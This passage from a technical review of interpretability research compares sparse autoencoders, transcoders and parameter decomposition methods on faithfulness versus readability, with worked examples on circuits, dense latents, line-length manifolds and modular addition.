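| End-to-end SAE with later-layer term vs ordinary SAE (Braun and colleagues) | Size, data, L0 roughly | Loss increase 29% to 61% smaller | No clear change |
| Skip transcoder vs SAE (Paulo and colleagues) | Size, data, L0 | Loss increase 12% to 67% smaller | Detection up 4 to 14 points |
| Plain transcoder vs SAE (Paulo and colleagues) | Size, data, L0 | Loss increase 12% to 85% larger | Detection up 9 to 10 points |
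| Richer encoder vs ordinary SAE (O'Neill and colleagues) | Size, data | Reconstruction error 10% smaller | Median F1 up about 0.2 |
| Cross-layer vs per-layer transcoder (Ameisen and colleagues) | Number of latents | Better | Better |
| Corrected neurons vs transcoder (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | Model | Better on predictions, worse on activations | Similar for top examples, worse over the full range |
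| Higher vs lower L0 (Karvonen and colleagues) | Design, size, data | Better | Often worse |
| Larger vs smaller dictionary (Karvonen and colleagues) | Design, data, similar range of L0 | Better | Better |
| Decomposition penalty vs none (*MetaSAEs*) | L0 | Slightly worse | Slightly better |

These cases don't support a general trade-off between fit and interpretability. The most consistent drop in interpretability comes from raising L0 within a single method, and even that drop didn't appear for the skip transcoder or in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. At a fixed L0, changes to the architecture or the training target often improved the fit without lowering the interpretability score, and sometimes improved both. Small differences in score are unreliable in either direction, since van der Ben and colleagues found that most of the variation in scores comes from choices in the scoring procedure. The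 human evidence is even more limited, because the blind ratings of transcoders and SAEs covered only 50 latents of each.

These researchers found no general trade-off between fit and interpretability, but they measured fit mostly by prediction loss or reconstruction error. A decomposition can improve on both measures by adding an unexplained linear map or by using latents that skip the network's own steps. Parameter decomposition has to pass stricter tests, and its subcomponents might be harder to interpret than end-to-end transcoder latents for reasons these comparisons couldn't detect.

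## Parameter decomposition: disputed scores and larger circuits

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) makes the stricter kind of faithfulness part of its training objective, so it is a good test of whether that faithfulness makes a decomposition harder to read. In a small language model, its developers found the units about as readable as transcoder latents. Another group trained VPD on single matrices of larger models, and the texts that activated a given unit seemed to a judge to have almost nothing in common. Circuit size is a separate problem. The developers' circuits that held up best under adversarial ablation had about 11 to 27 times as many units as those that only reproduced the model's prediction.

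### How VPD splits a network

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers of their four-layer model, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. The 24 matrices have 38,912 rank-one subcomponents in total. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Training repeats four steps:

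1. The original model processes a batch of text.
2. A second network reads the activations from all of the model's layers and gives every subcomponent a causal importance at every token.
3. A random draw and a short adversarial search each choose how much of every subcomponent to remove, within the limits that the causal importances set.
4. The altered models process the same text, and training adjusts the subcomponents and the second network to reduce the loss.

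The loss has five terms, with weights *β*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

| Term | What it penalises | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Changes in the output under the removals that the search finds | Mechanistic faithfulness |
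| Random | Changes in the output under random removals | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Importance | High causal importances | Few subcomponents needed on any input |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | Simple subcomponents |
| Remainder | The part of the weights that the subcomponents leave out | Subcomponents that nearly sum to the original weights |

The importance term works against the first two. For *B* texts of *T* tokens each, it is

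$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t,c} g_{b,t,c}^{\,p}$$

where *g* is the causal importance of subcomponent *c* at token *t* of text *b*. This term would be lowest if every importance were 0. But then the random draw and the search could remove anything, and the output would suffer. A subcomponent therefore keeps a high importance only where removing it does enough damage. If *p* is below 1, it is cheaper to rely on one subcomponent than to spread the work. With *p* = 0.3, the value the researchers use for circuits, one subcomponent with an importance of 1 costs 1, while two with importances of 0.5 cost about 1.62.

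The frequency term deals with a gap in this scheme. A rank-one matrix is simple, but it can still do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one thing when the activations pointed along its reading direction and another when they pointed the opposite way. The remedy is to charge more per use for subcomponents that are in use often:

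$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t,c} g_{b,t,c}^{\,p}\,\log_2(1+n_c), \qquad n_c = \sum_{b,t} g_{b,t,c}^{\,p}$$

Suppose two jobs each come up on 100 different tokens in a batch. If a single subcomponent does both, with an importance of 1 each time, the frequency term is 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530, before the division by *BT*. If two subcomponents do one job each, the total is 2 × 100 × log₂ 101, or about 1,332. The importance term is the same either way, so only the frequency term pushes training to separate the jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best penalty, and they point out that nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

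By the end of training, 9,972 subcomponents were in use, including 3,709 in the first layer and 848 in the second. The researchers developed a way to group subcomponents into larger components, but they seldom used it because single subcomponents were usually readable.

Two of the five terms favour subcomponents that matter on few tokens, and units active on little text tend to be easier to recognise. If VPD's units are readable, these two terms may contribute as much to that as the faithfulness terms do.

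### Good scores after a cutoff

Bushnaq and colleagues scored readability using intruder detection, with a language model as the judge. They counted a subcomponent as active on a token if its causal importance was above a cutoff. Raising the cutoff to 0.1 greatly improved the scores. The subcomponents then scored about the same as latents from transcoders trained locally (to reproduce activations at each layer), and better than latents from transcoders trained end to end on the model's final output.

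This result is more impressive because VPD also damaged the model's predictions less than the locally trained transcoders did at the same sparsity, whether measured by active units per matrix, active units per MLP output or weights in use. Training the transcoders end to end removed VPD's advantage in fit, but it also made them less readable. In this model, VPD therefore combined the readability of local training with a fit similar to that of end-to-end training. The transcoders seem to have lost readability in gaining a closer fit, unlike the end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues, whose training also kept later activations close to their original values.

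All of this depends on the cutoff of 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues defend it by pointing out that dropping the subcomponents with importances below 0.1 raises the model's prediction loss by only 0.01. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 adds another 0.07, so the subcomponents below 0.1 do matter much less on average than those between 0.1 and 0.5.

The masking rule also supports the cutoff. The adversarial search can already reduce a subcomponent with an importance of 0.05 to 5% of its strength. Treating that subcomponent as unneeded lets the search remove the last 5%, which is a small change for any one subcomponent, although many such changes could add up.

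These arguments justify leaving weak subcomponents out of an account of the model's predictions, but they don't fully justify the comparison with transcoders. Dropping weak activity makes most units look more coherent. For example, Paulo and Belrose's human judges found the intruder more often when the examples came only from an SAE latent's strongest activity. Applying a cutoff only to VPD could therefore bias the comparison in its favor.

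However, a cutoff may make the comparison fairer, because the transcoders used BatchTopK, which already sets all but the strongest latents to zero, and VPD has no such step. The cleanest check would be to score both methods over a range of cutoffs. Using one definition of "active" throughout would also help. The average of 205 active subcomponents per token counts every subcomponent with an importance above 0, but the good intruder scores cover only those above 0.1.

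### Near-chance scores in larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on larger models while developing a rival method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD also uses rank-one pieces, but it switches them on and off differently. If *x* is the input to a weight matrix, ASPD approximates the matrix's output as

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^{\top}x)\,u_c$$

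where *v* and *u* are a piece's reading and writing directions, and *g* is 1 if the piece is active and 0 otherwise. A sparse encoder decides which pieces are active. The same encoder has to rebuild the model's residual stream (the running vector that each layer adds to), as an SAE would. Each piece of the weights thus shares its on–off switch with something very like an SAE latent. Training minimises the error in the matrix's output and the error in the rebuilt residual stream. It doesn't require the pieces to sum to the original weights, so ASPD is a parameter decomposition in a looser sense than VPD.

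Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. They trained every method on 2 billion tokens, with 24,576 pieces for GPT-2 small and 36,864 for the other two models. For comparison, they also trained a transcoder on each matrix and a version of VPD with an extra loss term for error in the matrix's own output, called local error. They then gave Llama 3.3 70B the intruder test on 200 units per method, with ten trials per unit. The intruders came from other units that were active about as often. Chance is 0.20, and the 95% intervals are ±0.02 to ±0.04 around each score.

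| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importances above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with local error term | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| VPD with local error term, importances above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The first column agrees with the original VPD results, though it comes from a second group that used its own training runs and a different model. On GPT-2 small, the cutoff raised VPD's score substantially, from 0.37 to 0.53, making VPD about as readable as the transcoder, which scored 0.54.

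In the two larger models, the cutoff did little for standard VPD but more for the version with the local error term. Cao and colleagues conclude that even this version failed to produce interpretable units in those models, but its scores of 0.38 and 0.34 are well above chance. On Gemma, 0.38 is also higher than the transcoder's 0.29, so that matrix may be hard for any method that lacks ASPD's access to the residual stream. Cao and colleagues suspect this too, because the matrix takes its input from inside an MLP layer, where the activations may carry less information than the residual stream. They found that methods that use such inputs tend to learn many units that are active on only a few unrelated tokens.

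ASPD's own scores also need careful interpretation. An intruder test depends only on when a unit is active, and ASPD trains that activity partly to reconstruct the residual stream. Its units might be interpretable for the same reason that SAE latents are, even if their weight components did nothing coherent.

Cao and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second test. They trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output and found the SAE latent that each weight piece affected most. A judge then rated how similar in meaning the texts that activated the piece were to those that activated the latent, from 1 (different) to 3 (similar). After subtracting the average for random pairs, ASPD scored 1.02 on GPT-2 small, 0.30 on Gemma and 0.61 on Qwen. VPD scored 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17. ASPD's pieces tend to write something related to the texts that activate them, but the match is weak on Gemma,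 where a perfect score could be as high as 2.

### Edits that missed their targets

If a decomposition has found separate mechanisms, removing a few subcomponents should change some things and leave the rest alone. Cao and colleagues tested this with the same separate SAEs. They chose a target SAE latent, subtracted the weight pieces with the largest estimated effect on it, and measured how much of the total change in the SAE's latents fell on the target. They then divided this share by the share for an equal number of random pieces:

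$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of change on the target, chosen pieces}}{\text{share of change on the target, random pieces}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that choosing the pieces carefully gained nothing. With one target at a time, VPD's ratio was 0.9 on GPT-2 small, 0.5 on Gemma and 0.9 on Qwen, while ASPD's was 3.1, 2.7 and 6.7. With several targets at once on Qwen, ASPD's ratio reached 11.1 and VPD's was 0.8. Even ASPD's edits were far from precise. In the single-target test on Qwen, only about 5% of the change fell on the target.

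This test may favour ASPD and the transcoder, because their training resembles that of the SAE used to measure the result. A real mechanism could write to many SAE latents at once, and a decomposition that found it would score badly. VPD's edits were also no better than random on GPT-2 small, where its units were readable, so the size of the larger models can't be the only reason for the poor edits.

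Some edits to the original 67-million-parameter decomposition have been successful. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their manual edit to the emoticon subcomponent with LoRA adapters, which are small trained additions to a weight matrix. When they measured side effects across the whole dataset, adapters trained on 947 examples beat the manual edit, but adapters trained on ten did not. The researchers say they chose a favourable case, since the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes a small hackathon project on the same model, in which results improved when the author restricted training to the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. Both are single examples, and both changed a subcomponent instead of deleting it, so they don't directly contradict the results of Cao and colleagues.

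### Faithful but unreadable, or simply a failed decomposition

Cao and colleagues don't report how faithful any of their decompositions were, so it's unclear whether the near-chance scores reflect an accurate but unreadable description of the larger models by VPD. If they do, they are strong evidence of a conflict between faithfulness and interpretability. The main results and appendices cover readability, overlap between units, matching meanings and edits, but give no reconstruction error, prediction loss or adversarial divergence for VPD, ASPD or the transcoders. The training objectives include terms of this kind, but that doesn't guarantee low values after training.

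The other reading is that the decomposition failed, and the best evidence for this is how much the units overlapped. For each pair of units, Cao and colleagues divided the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. On Gemma, the average was 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for ASPD, and the cutoff of 0.1 didn't reduce the VPD average. A decomposition is supposed to separate pieces that the network uses on different inputs, and it probably hasn't done so when two typical units share nearly half of their combined tokens. The evidence is weaker on Qwen, where the overlap was 0.18.

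The way Cao and colleagues trained VPD could explain a failure. They split one matrix in the middle of a deep model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues split all 24 matrices of a shallow model together. In the deep model, the effect of removing a piece has to pass through many intact layers before it reaches the output, where VPD measures it. Cao and colleagues argue that this gives a poor training signal, which is why they tried adding the local error term.

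They also found VPD's sparsity penalty hard to control because it was often too weak or too strong. Adjusting it automatically during training didn't help, with scores of 0.34 on GPT-2 small and 0.20 on Qwen. But they used the same weights for VPD's standard loss terms on all three models, and VPD's developers might have tuned them differently for each.

The low scores are more likely due to a failed decomposition, at least for Gemma. That would still count against VPD, because a method that works only on a small model is of limited use. Bushnaq and colleagues list scaling as future work and expect it to need better adversarial searches and a better network for estimating causal importance. But if the decomposition failed, the low scores are weak evidence about whether faithful units are readable.

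### Adding and removing the faithfulness terms

Cao and colleagues came closer to a direct test in an appendix, where they added VPD's faithfulness terms to transcoders and removed them from VPD. For the transcoders, one added term required the pieces to sum to the original weights, and another required the output to be preserved when inactive latents were switched on at random. The scores below are for intruder detection without a cutoff.

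| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Transcoder, pieces must sum to the weights | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Transcoder, random switching | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| VPD with local error term | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| The same without the sum requirement | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| The same without random and adversarial removal | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

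In the transcoder rows, greater faithfulness appears to lower the score sharply. On Qwen, requiring the pieces to sum to the weights cut the score from 0.60 to 0.36, and random switching lowered it almost to chance. But the results are mixed for VPD. Without the removal terms, the score rose slightly on the two larger models but fell from 0.43 to 0.28 on GPT-2 small, the only model where VPD's units were clearly readable.

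A transcoder is also badly suited to random switching. Its latents are inactive when their input is negative, so switching one on adds a negative amount of whatever it normally writes. The design does nothing to make thousands of these contributions cancel out. The added term may have badly damaged the transcoders without making them faithful, as the edits suggest. Random switching should encourage pieces that a researcher can remove independently, yet the single-target ratio fell from 3.0 to 0.6 on GPT-2 small and from 2.5 to 1.0 on Qwen. Because of these results, Cao and colleagues left the removal terms out of ASPD. They still think the terms could be valuable, but are unsure whether independently removable pieces can be obtained in practice.

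So the experiment raises the possibility of a trade-off but doesn't establish one. To settle the question, someone would have to measure how well each version withstands the removals it was trained for, then compare readability among the versions that pass.

### Two accounts of one prediction

The conflict is easier to see in circuits, which are sets of units that together produce a behaviour. After "The princess lost", the 67-million-parameter model gives *her* a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents are active even on a short prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a smaller set that accounts for this one prediction. They kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new causal importances, penalising larger sets and rewarding a high probability on *her*.

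They did this in two ways. One ran the model with only the selected subcomponents. The other also used random removals and a four-step adversarial search. The table shows the probability of the correct word under three treatments of the subcomponents outside the set. It also includes results from the same procedure for *his* after "The prince lost", which has a probability of 0.512 in the original model.

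| Prompt and set | All others removed | Random removal | Adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princess, 6 units | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Princess, 150 units | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Prince, 160 units | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

To draw a set as a graph, the researchers estimate how strongly each subcomponent influences each later one:

$$\text{attribution}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}$$

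Here *a* is how strongly a subcomponent responds to the activations, and *g* is its causal importance. The derivative measures how much *c* would change if *c′* changed slightly. The star means the derivative includes only the direct effect, not influence that passes through other subcomponents.

The six-unit graph is easy to follow. Four of its units form a chain from *princess* through the first MLP layer to attention in the last layer, which carries the information that the subject is female to the position of *lost*. The other two respond to the verb *lost* and make a pronoun more likely. One of the six units is still hard to label, since it responds to women's names but also to various scientific contexts. The 150-unit graph contains almost exactly these two pathways as its strongest routes, along with well over a hundred other units. Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain the whole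 graph.

### What the small graph omits

Six units predict *her* with more confidence than the whole model does, which is the first sign of trouble. The procedure rewards a high probability on *her*, not a match to the whole model's 0.586. Leaving out computations that favour other words therefore improves the score, and the units that suppress those words are then no longer needed.

An invented example shows why this problem stays hidden until the adversarial test. Suppose the six units add 3 to the score of *her*. Of the omitted units, one adds 4 to the score of *the* and another subtracts 4. If these are the only two possible words, *her* has a probability of about 0.95 when both omitted units are present or both are absent. If only the first is present, the probability drops to 0.27. Random partial removals usually leave similar amounts of both units, so they seldom expose the problem.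 An adversarial search finds it immediately because it can keep the first unit and remove the second.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain the real failure similarly, saying that the six units are enough to make *her* likely but do not suppress other pathways that would predict different words. The adversarial search also pushed the probability of *her* below 0.0005 for a 14-unit graph selected with random removals.

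In the second case study, the model is given the text `< u , v` and predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. The adversarial procedure kept 158 subcomponents, and the simpler one kept 14. In the graph of 14 subcomponents, the researchers trace a route from the opening bracket through the first MLP layer and the attention in the third layer. But attention in the second layer also matters. When they removed that layer's attention outputs at *v* from the original model, the probability of the closing bracket fell to 0.015.

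They then removed the same outputs from the larger graph. When everything outside the graph was also absent, the probability stayed at about 1.000, as if the second layer's attention had no effect. Under adversarial removal, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the original model. Only the adversarial test therefore agreed with the direct experiment on the model. In that experiment, however, the model's top prediction became the end of the document, which suggests that the removal damaged more than its handling of brackets.

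### How much of the larger graph is necessary

The gap between six and 150 units exaggerates the effect of the adversarial test, because Bushnaq and colleagues also penalized size much more heavily for the small princess graph (a weight of 1.0, compared with 0.09 for the large one). The collapse under adversarial removal is still real, but a graph selected with the lighter penalty and no search might have had many more than six units.

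Some of the 150 units may be in the graph only because they counteract the search. When the search evaluates the whole decomposition, it must use the same removals on many texts. When it tests a graph for a single prompt, it can combine small interferences that ruin that one prediction, and the procedure then keeps units that counteract them. Bushnaq and colleagues think that all 150 units probably play some role, since the penalty would otherwise have removed them, but that role could be to counteract the interference rather than to contribute to the model's normal computation.

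The large graph is incomplete too. Its adversarial probability is 0.443, below the model's 0.586, even though the adversarial search ran for only four steps and was the same kind used to select the graph. The graph can't be run by itself to produce the model's output, because it records how much one subcomponent influences another on this prompt but not the function that connects them. The influence estimates can also be inaccurate. For example, when an attention layer already attends strongly to one token, a small change has little effect, so the attribution understates the effect of removing the earlier subcomponent.

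### Small graphs as summaries

A small graph can identify parts of the network that matter, even though it is a poor basis for saying that the rest is irrelevant. In the princess example, the last unit in the chain from *princess* also has the largest direct influence on *her* in the 150-unit graph. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed it from the original model, the top prediction changed to *his*, which confirms the unit's importance without relying on either graph. In the bracket example, two MLP units have the largest direct influence in both the 14-unit and the 158-unit graph, and removing both from the original model reduced the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.046. Much of the lost probability moved to other closing symbols, so the model apparently still represented that something was open, but not which kind of bracket.

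The six princess units also work on a sentence that the researchers did not use to select them. After "The lady lost", the units give *her* a probability of 0.895 when everything else is removed, but only 0.275 under random removal. A graph that worked only for the word *princess* would have failed on this sentence.

Small graphs can also suggest hypotheses. The simpler procedure also found six units for "The prince lost", and the four that carry information from *prince* respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess prompt on these six units alone, the model predicted *his*. They suggest that the model treats male pronouns as the default unless something indicates a female subject. The experiment that removed one unit from the original model fits this idea, since the prediction changed to *his* without the female signal. This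 pattern would have been much harder to notice among 160 units, even though 95 of the 150 in the princess graph appear at the same positions in the prince graph.

At present, a causal importance is a nearly yes-or-no measure of whether the model needs a subcomponent. To get both short and long descriptions from a single decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training the second network to estimate how detailed a description must be before each subcomponent is worth including. A reader could then start with the few subcomponents that affect the output most and add others until the description recovers the model's full performance, knowing the remaining error at each stage.

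## Faithful units that are hard to read

VPD's near-chance intruder scores on larger models probably came from failed decompositions, but a correct unit can score badly too. The text that activates it may not reveal its role, or it may be active on so much text that no theme stands out. It may be one piece of a larger geometric shape. Or the network may rely on a pattern that people have no concept for. Researchers have documented cases of all four. The best evidence that the network uses these units and patterns comes from experiments, not from reading examples.

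### Roles that do not show in the text

Most of the subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues describe respond to recognisable kinds of text. Two in the second layer's attention, q:149 and q:497, instead tend to be active on the tokens just after the first token of a sequence. The automatic labels don't seem to reflect this. A judge reading a short snippet usually can't tell where in the sequence it came from, so a role that depends on position is hard to discover and test.

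The letter *q* marks a piece of the matrix that produces queries, and *k* a piece of the one that produces keys. An attention head compares the query at the current token with the key at each earlier token, and takes more information from the tokens that match best. The network needs q:316 on 96.7% of tokens and k:329 on 99.8%. A list of the tokens that activate either piece would therefore include almost every token, and an intruder for k:329 would have to come from the remaining 0.2%.

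Bushnaq and colleagues found this pair's role without relying on examples. In the weights, the two match strongly when the tokens are close together and weakly or negatively when they are far apart. When the researchers removed query subcomponents one at a time, only removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. The pair's role, attending to the last few tokens, is simple to state, but no sample of text on which the pair is active would suggest it.

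The same query subcomponent also works with k:119, which the network needs on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines. Together they direct attention to the previous boundary in the text, often further back. A label for q:316 alone would have to cover both jobs.

A label can also describe the active tokens correctly but miss what makes the unit matter. Subcomponent q:308 responds strongly to most forms of *to be* and to similar verbs. However, it usually matters only when a word such as *there* or *it* came earlier, as in "there is" but not "she is". The difference depends on whether an earlier token supplies a matching key, so highlighting the verb doesn't show when the subcomponent matters.

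Some necessary units may have no topic. In the bracket example, removing all but one of the last layer's attention output subcomponents lowered the probability of the closing bracket only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction, probably because it sets the typical size of the activations. Another subcomponent in that example is active on short passages, as if between an opening mark and a closing one, but the researchers couldn't work out which marks.

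### Units that are active much of the time

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined SAE latents active on more than 10% of tokens. These dense latents are hard to interpret from examples, and some researchers had tried to remove them with a penalty in the training loss.

Sun and colleagues tested whether training creates dense latents regardless of the data. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the part of the activations spanned by its dense latents, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead deleted the part spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Dense latents therefore reflect something in Gemma's activations, although this experiment doesn't show that Gemma uses it.

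Many dense latents come in opposite pairs. The researchers measured this with

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where *e* is the direction a latent reads and *d* is the direction it writes. If two latents are opposite in both respects, each cosine is close to −1 and the product is close to 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions.

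Some dense latents in layer 25 lie partly along directions that have little direct effect on the scores of possible next tokens. The text that activates them has no clear theme. They can still affect the prediction, because Gemma rescales its activations to a standard size before computing the scores, so a large component along these directions makes the other components smaller.

For example, suppose rescaling gives every vector a length of 5, and one vector has a component of length 4 along an ignored direction. Its remaining component, which favours one word over another, then has a length of 3, since 3² + 4² = 5². With only two possible words, a score difference of 3 gives the favoured word a probability of 0.95. Without the ignored component, rescaling would increase the difference to 5 and the probability to 0.99.

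When Sun and colleagues removed the information along one such pair, Gemma's predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they froze the rescaling. This pair seems to regulate the model's confidence, which a list of topics would not reveal. Some other latents of this kind had negligible effects, so they may do something else.

In the middle layers, some dense latents seem to change meaning from one text to the next. In one document, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, while its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another document, the first was active on healthcare and the second on a press conference. A language model gave the first latent specific labels, such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series", when its five examples came from one text, but vague labels, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts",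 when they came from different texts.

Sun and colleagues then pushed Gemma's activations towards one latent or the other while the model continued a text. An AI judge compared the continuations with examples of each latent. The judge was unsure which latent a continuation resembled in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. The researchers suggest that such a pair works like a register that stores the text's current topic. An interpretability score based on examples from many texts would make a register look incoherent. The latents could also have an abstract meaning that nobody has recognised.

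Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features. Dense latents may also span the right subspace of the activations but point in the wrong directions within it. Because dense latents are often active together, mixtures of the true directions can reconstruct the activations as well as the true directions themselves. In that case, the SAE would be part of the reason a latent is unreadable, even though the model uses the information the latent carries.

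### Pieces of a curve

A unit may also make little sense on its own because it describes one part of a shape. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Although the model receives tokens instead of characters, it has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the line width and judge whether the next word will fit.

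The researchers used a sparse dictionary with 10 million latents, similar to an SAE. Ten of the latents track the character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time. The researchers also averaged the model's activations at every count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which lay in order along a twisting curve.

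Such a curve is a one-dimensional manifold. It bends through six dimensions, but a single number, the count, identifies a point on it. The ten latents mark places along the curve, and their relative strengths locate the points in between.

The bending allows an attention head to compare the count with the line width. A simplified version uses a circle, with 2 degrees for each character. The head rotates the count *i* by 10 degrees before comparing it with the width *k*:

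$$\text{match} = \cos\big(2^\circ \times (i + 5 - k)\big)$$

The match is strongest when *i* is 5 less than *k*, so the head detects that five characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored both numbers as lengths along a straight line, the match would be their product, which grows with the count and never peaks. Several heads in Haiku use different offsets, and together they estimate how much room is left.

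Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that Haiku uses the curve. When they replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count, the model's line-breaking changed accordingly. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a similar curve over the training of a small model. Removing the counting directions had no effect early in training, but their influence on line breaks grew later.

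The individual latents describe this mechanism correctly but in fragments. With ten latents for the count and ten for the width, a reader would have to examine up to 100 connections instead of one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax, and it is an example of what Olah calls a failure of simplicity. The latents were still useful, because the researchers had made little progress in their first attempt to find the mechanism without them.

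The researchers could not identify the latents' roles just by reading examples. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their differences became clear only when the researchers tested them on artificial text with known line widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar latents in open models, including one in Llama 3.1 8B that is most active about 62 characters into a line. The automatic labels often sounded plausible but missed the latents' role in tracking position.

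Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, found that ordered quantities formed clean curves when a model could compute them locally from the tokens themselves. When the model had to combine information across positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

### Addition on a circle

Readability can depend a lot on the reader's tools. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. The network learned to perform addition as rotation.

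With 5 in place of 113, each step is a turn of 72 degrees. To add 3 and 4, the network would represent 3 as 216 degrees and 4 as 288 degrees, storing the cosine and sine of each angle. It would then combine them with a standard identity:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

Here this gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95), or about −0.81. A similar identity gives a sine of 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, which is two steps round the circle, and 3 + 4 is indeed 2 modulo 5. The network scores each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum:

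| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers, one circle is not enough, because the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The trained network therefore uses five circles, on which one step is a turn of 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 360/113 degrees. It adds up the scores:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\Big), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

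Every circle gives the right answer the highest score, but which wrong answers score nearly as high varies from circle to circle. If the weights *α* all equal 1, the right answer scores 5 in total, while an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

A unit's activity can follow the cosine of the first number's angle on the circle with *k* = 42. Such a unit is most active on 0, 35, 78, 43 and 70. Someone who saw only these numbers would probably find nothing they have in common, and an intruder such as 50 would not stand out. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves, reduces the unit's activity to a single wave. For 433 of the trained network's 512 neurons, a single frequency accounts for over 85% of the neuron's variation.

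Nanda and colleagues found this description readable and also tested it. Replacing each of those 433 neurons with a simple formula in one frequency raised the network's loss by only 3%. Removing the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers (about 4.73). Stricter replacements, which kept only the waves for the sum, made the loss 77% lower than the network's own. The formulas therefore leave out something the network does, even if it only raises the loss. The tests also used fixed replacements and did not search for the worst case.

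The network is tiny, and the analysis took a lot of manual work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers found different circuits when they changed the architecture or training settings, and looks for one algorithm behind them. Exactly how a trained network turns these waves into the right answer was still a research question in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

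### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers may use patterns that are invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst small change *δ* to each image:

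$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

To test whether useful features can be non-robust, the researchers altered training images very slightly until a standard classifier assigned them to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the images with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new classifier only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

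| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
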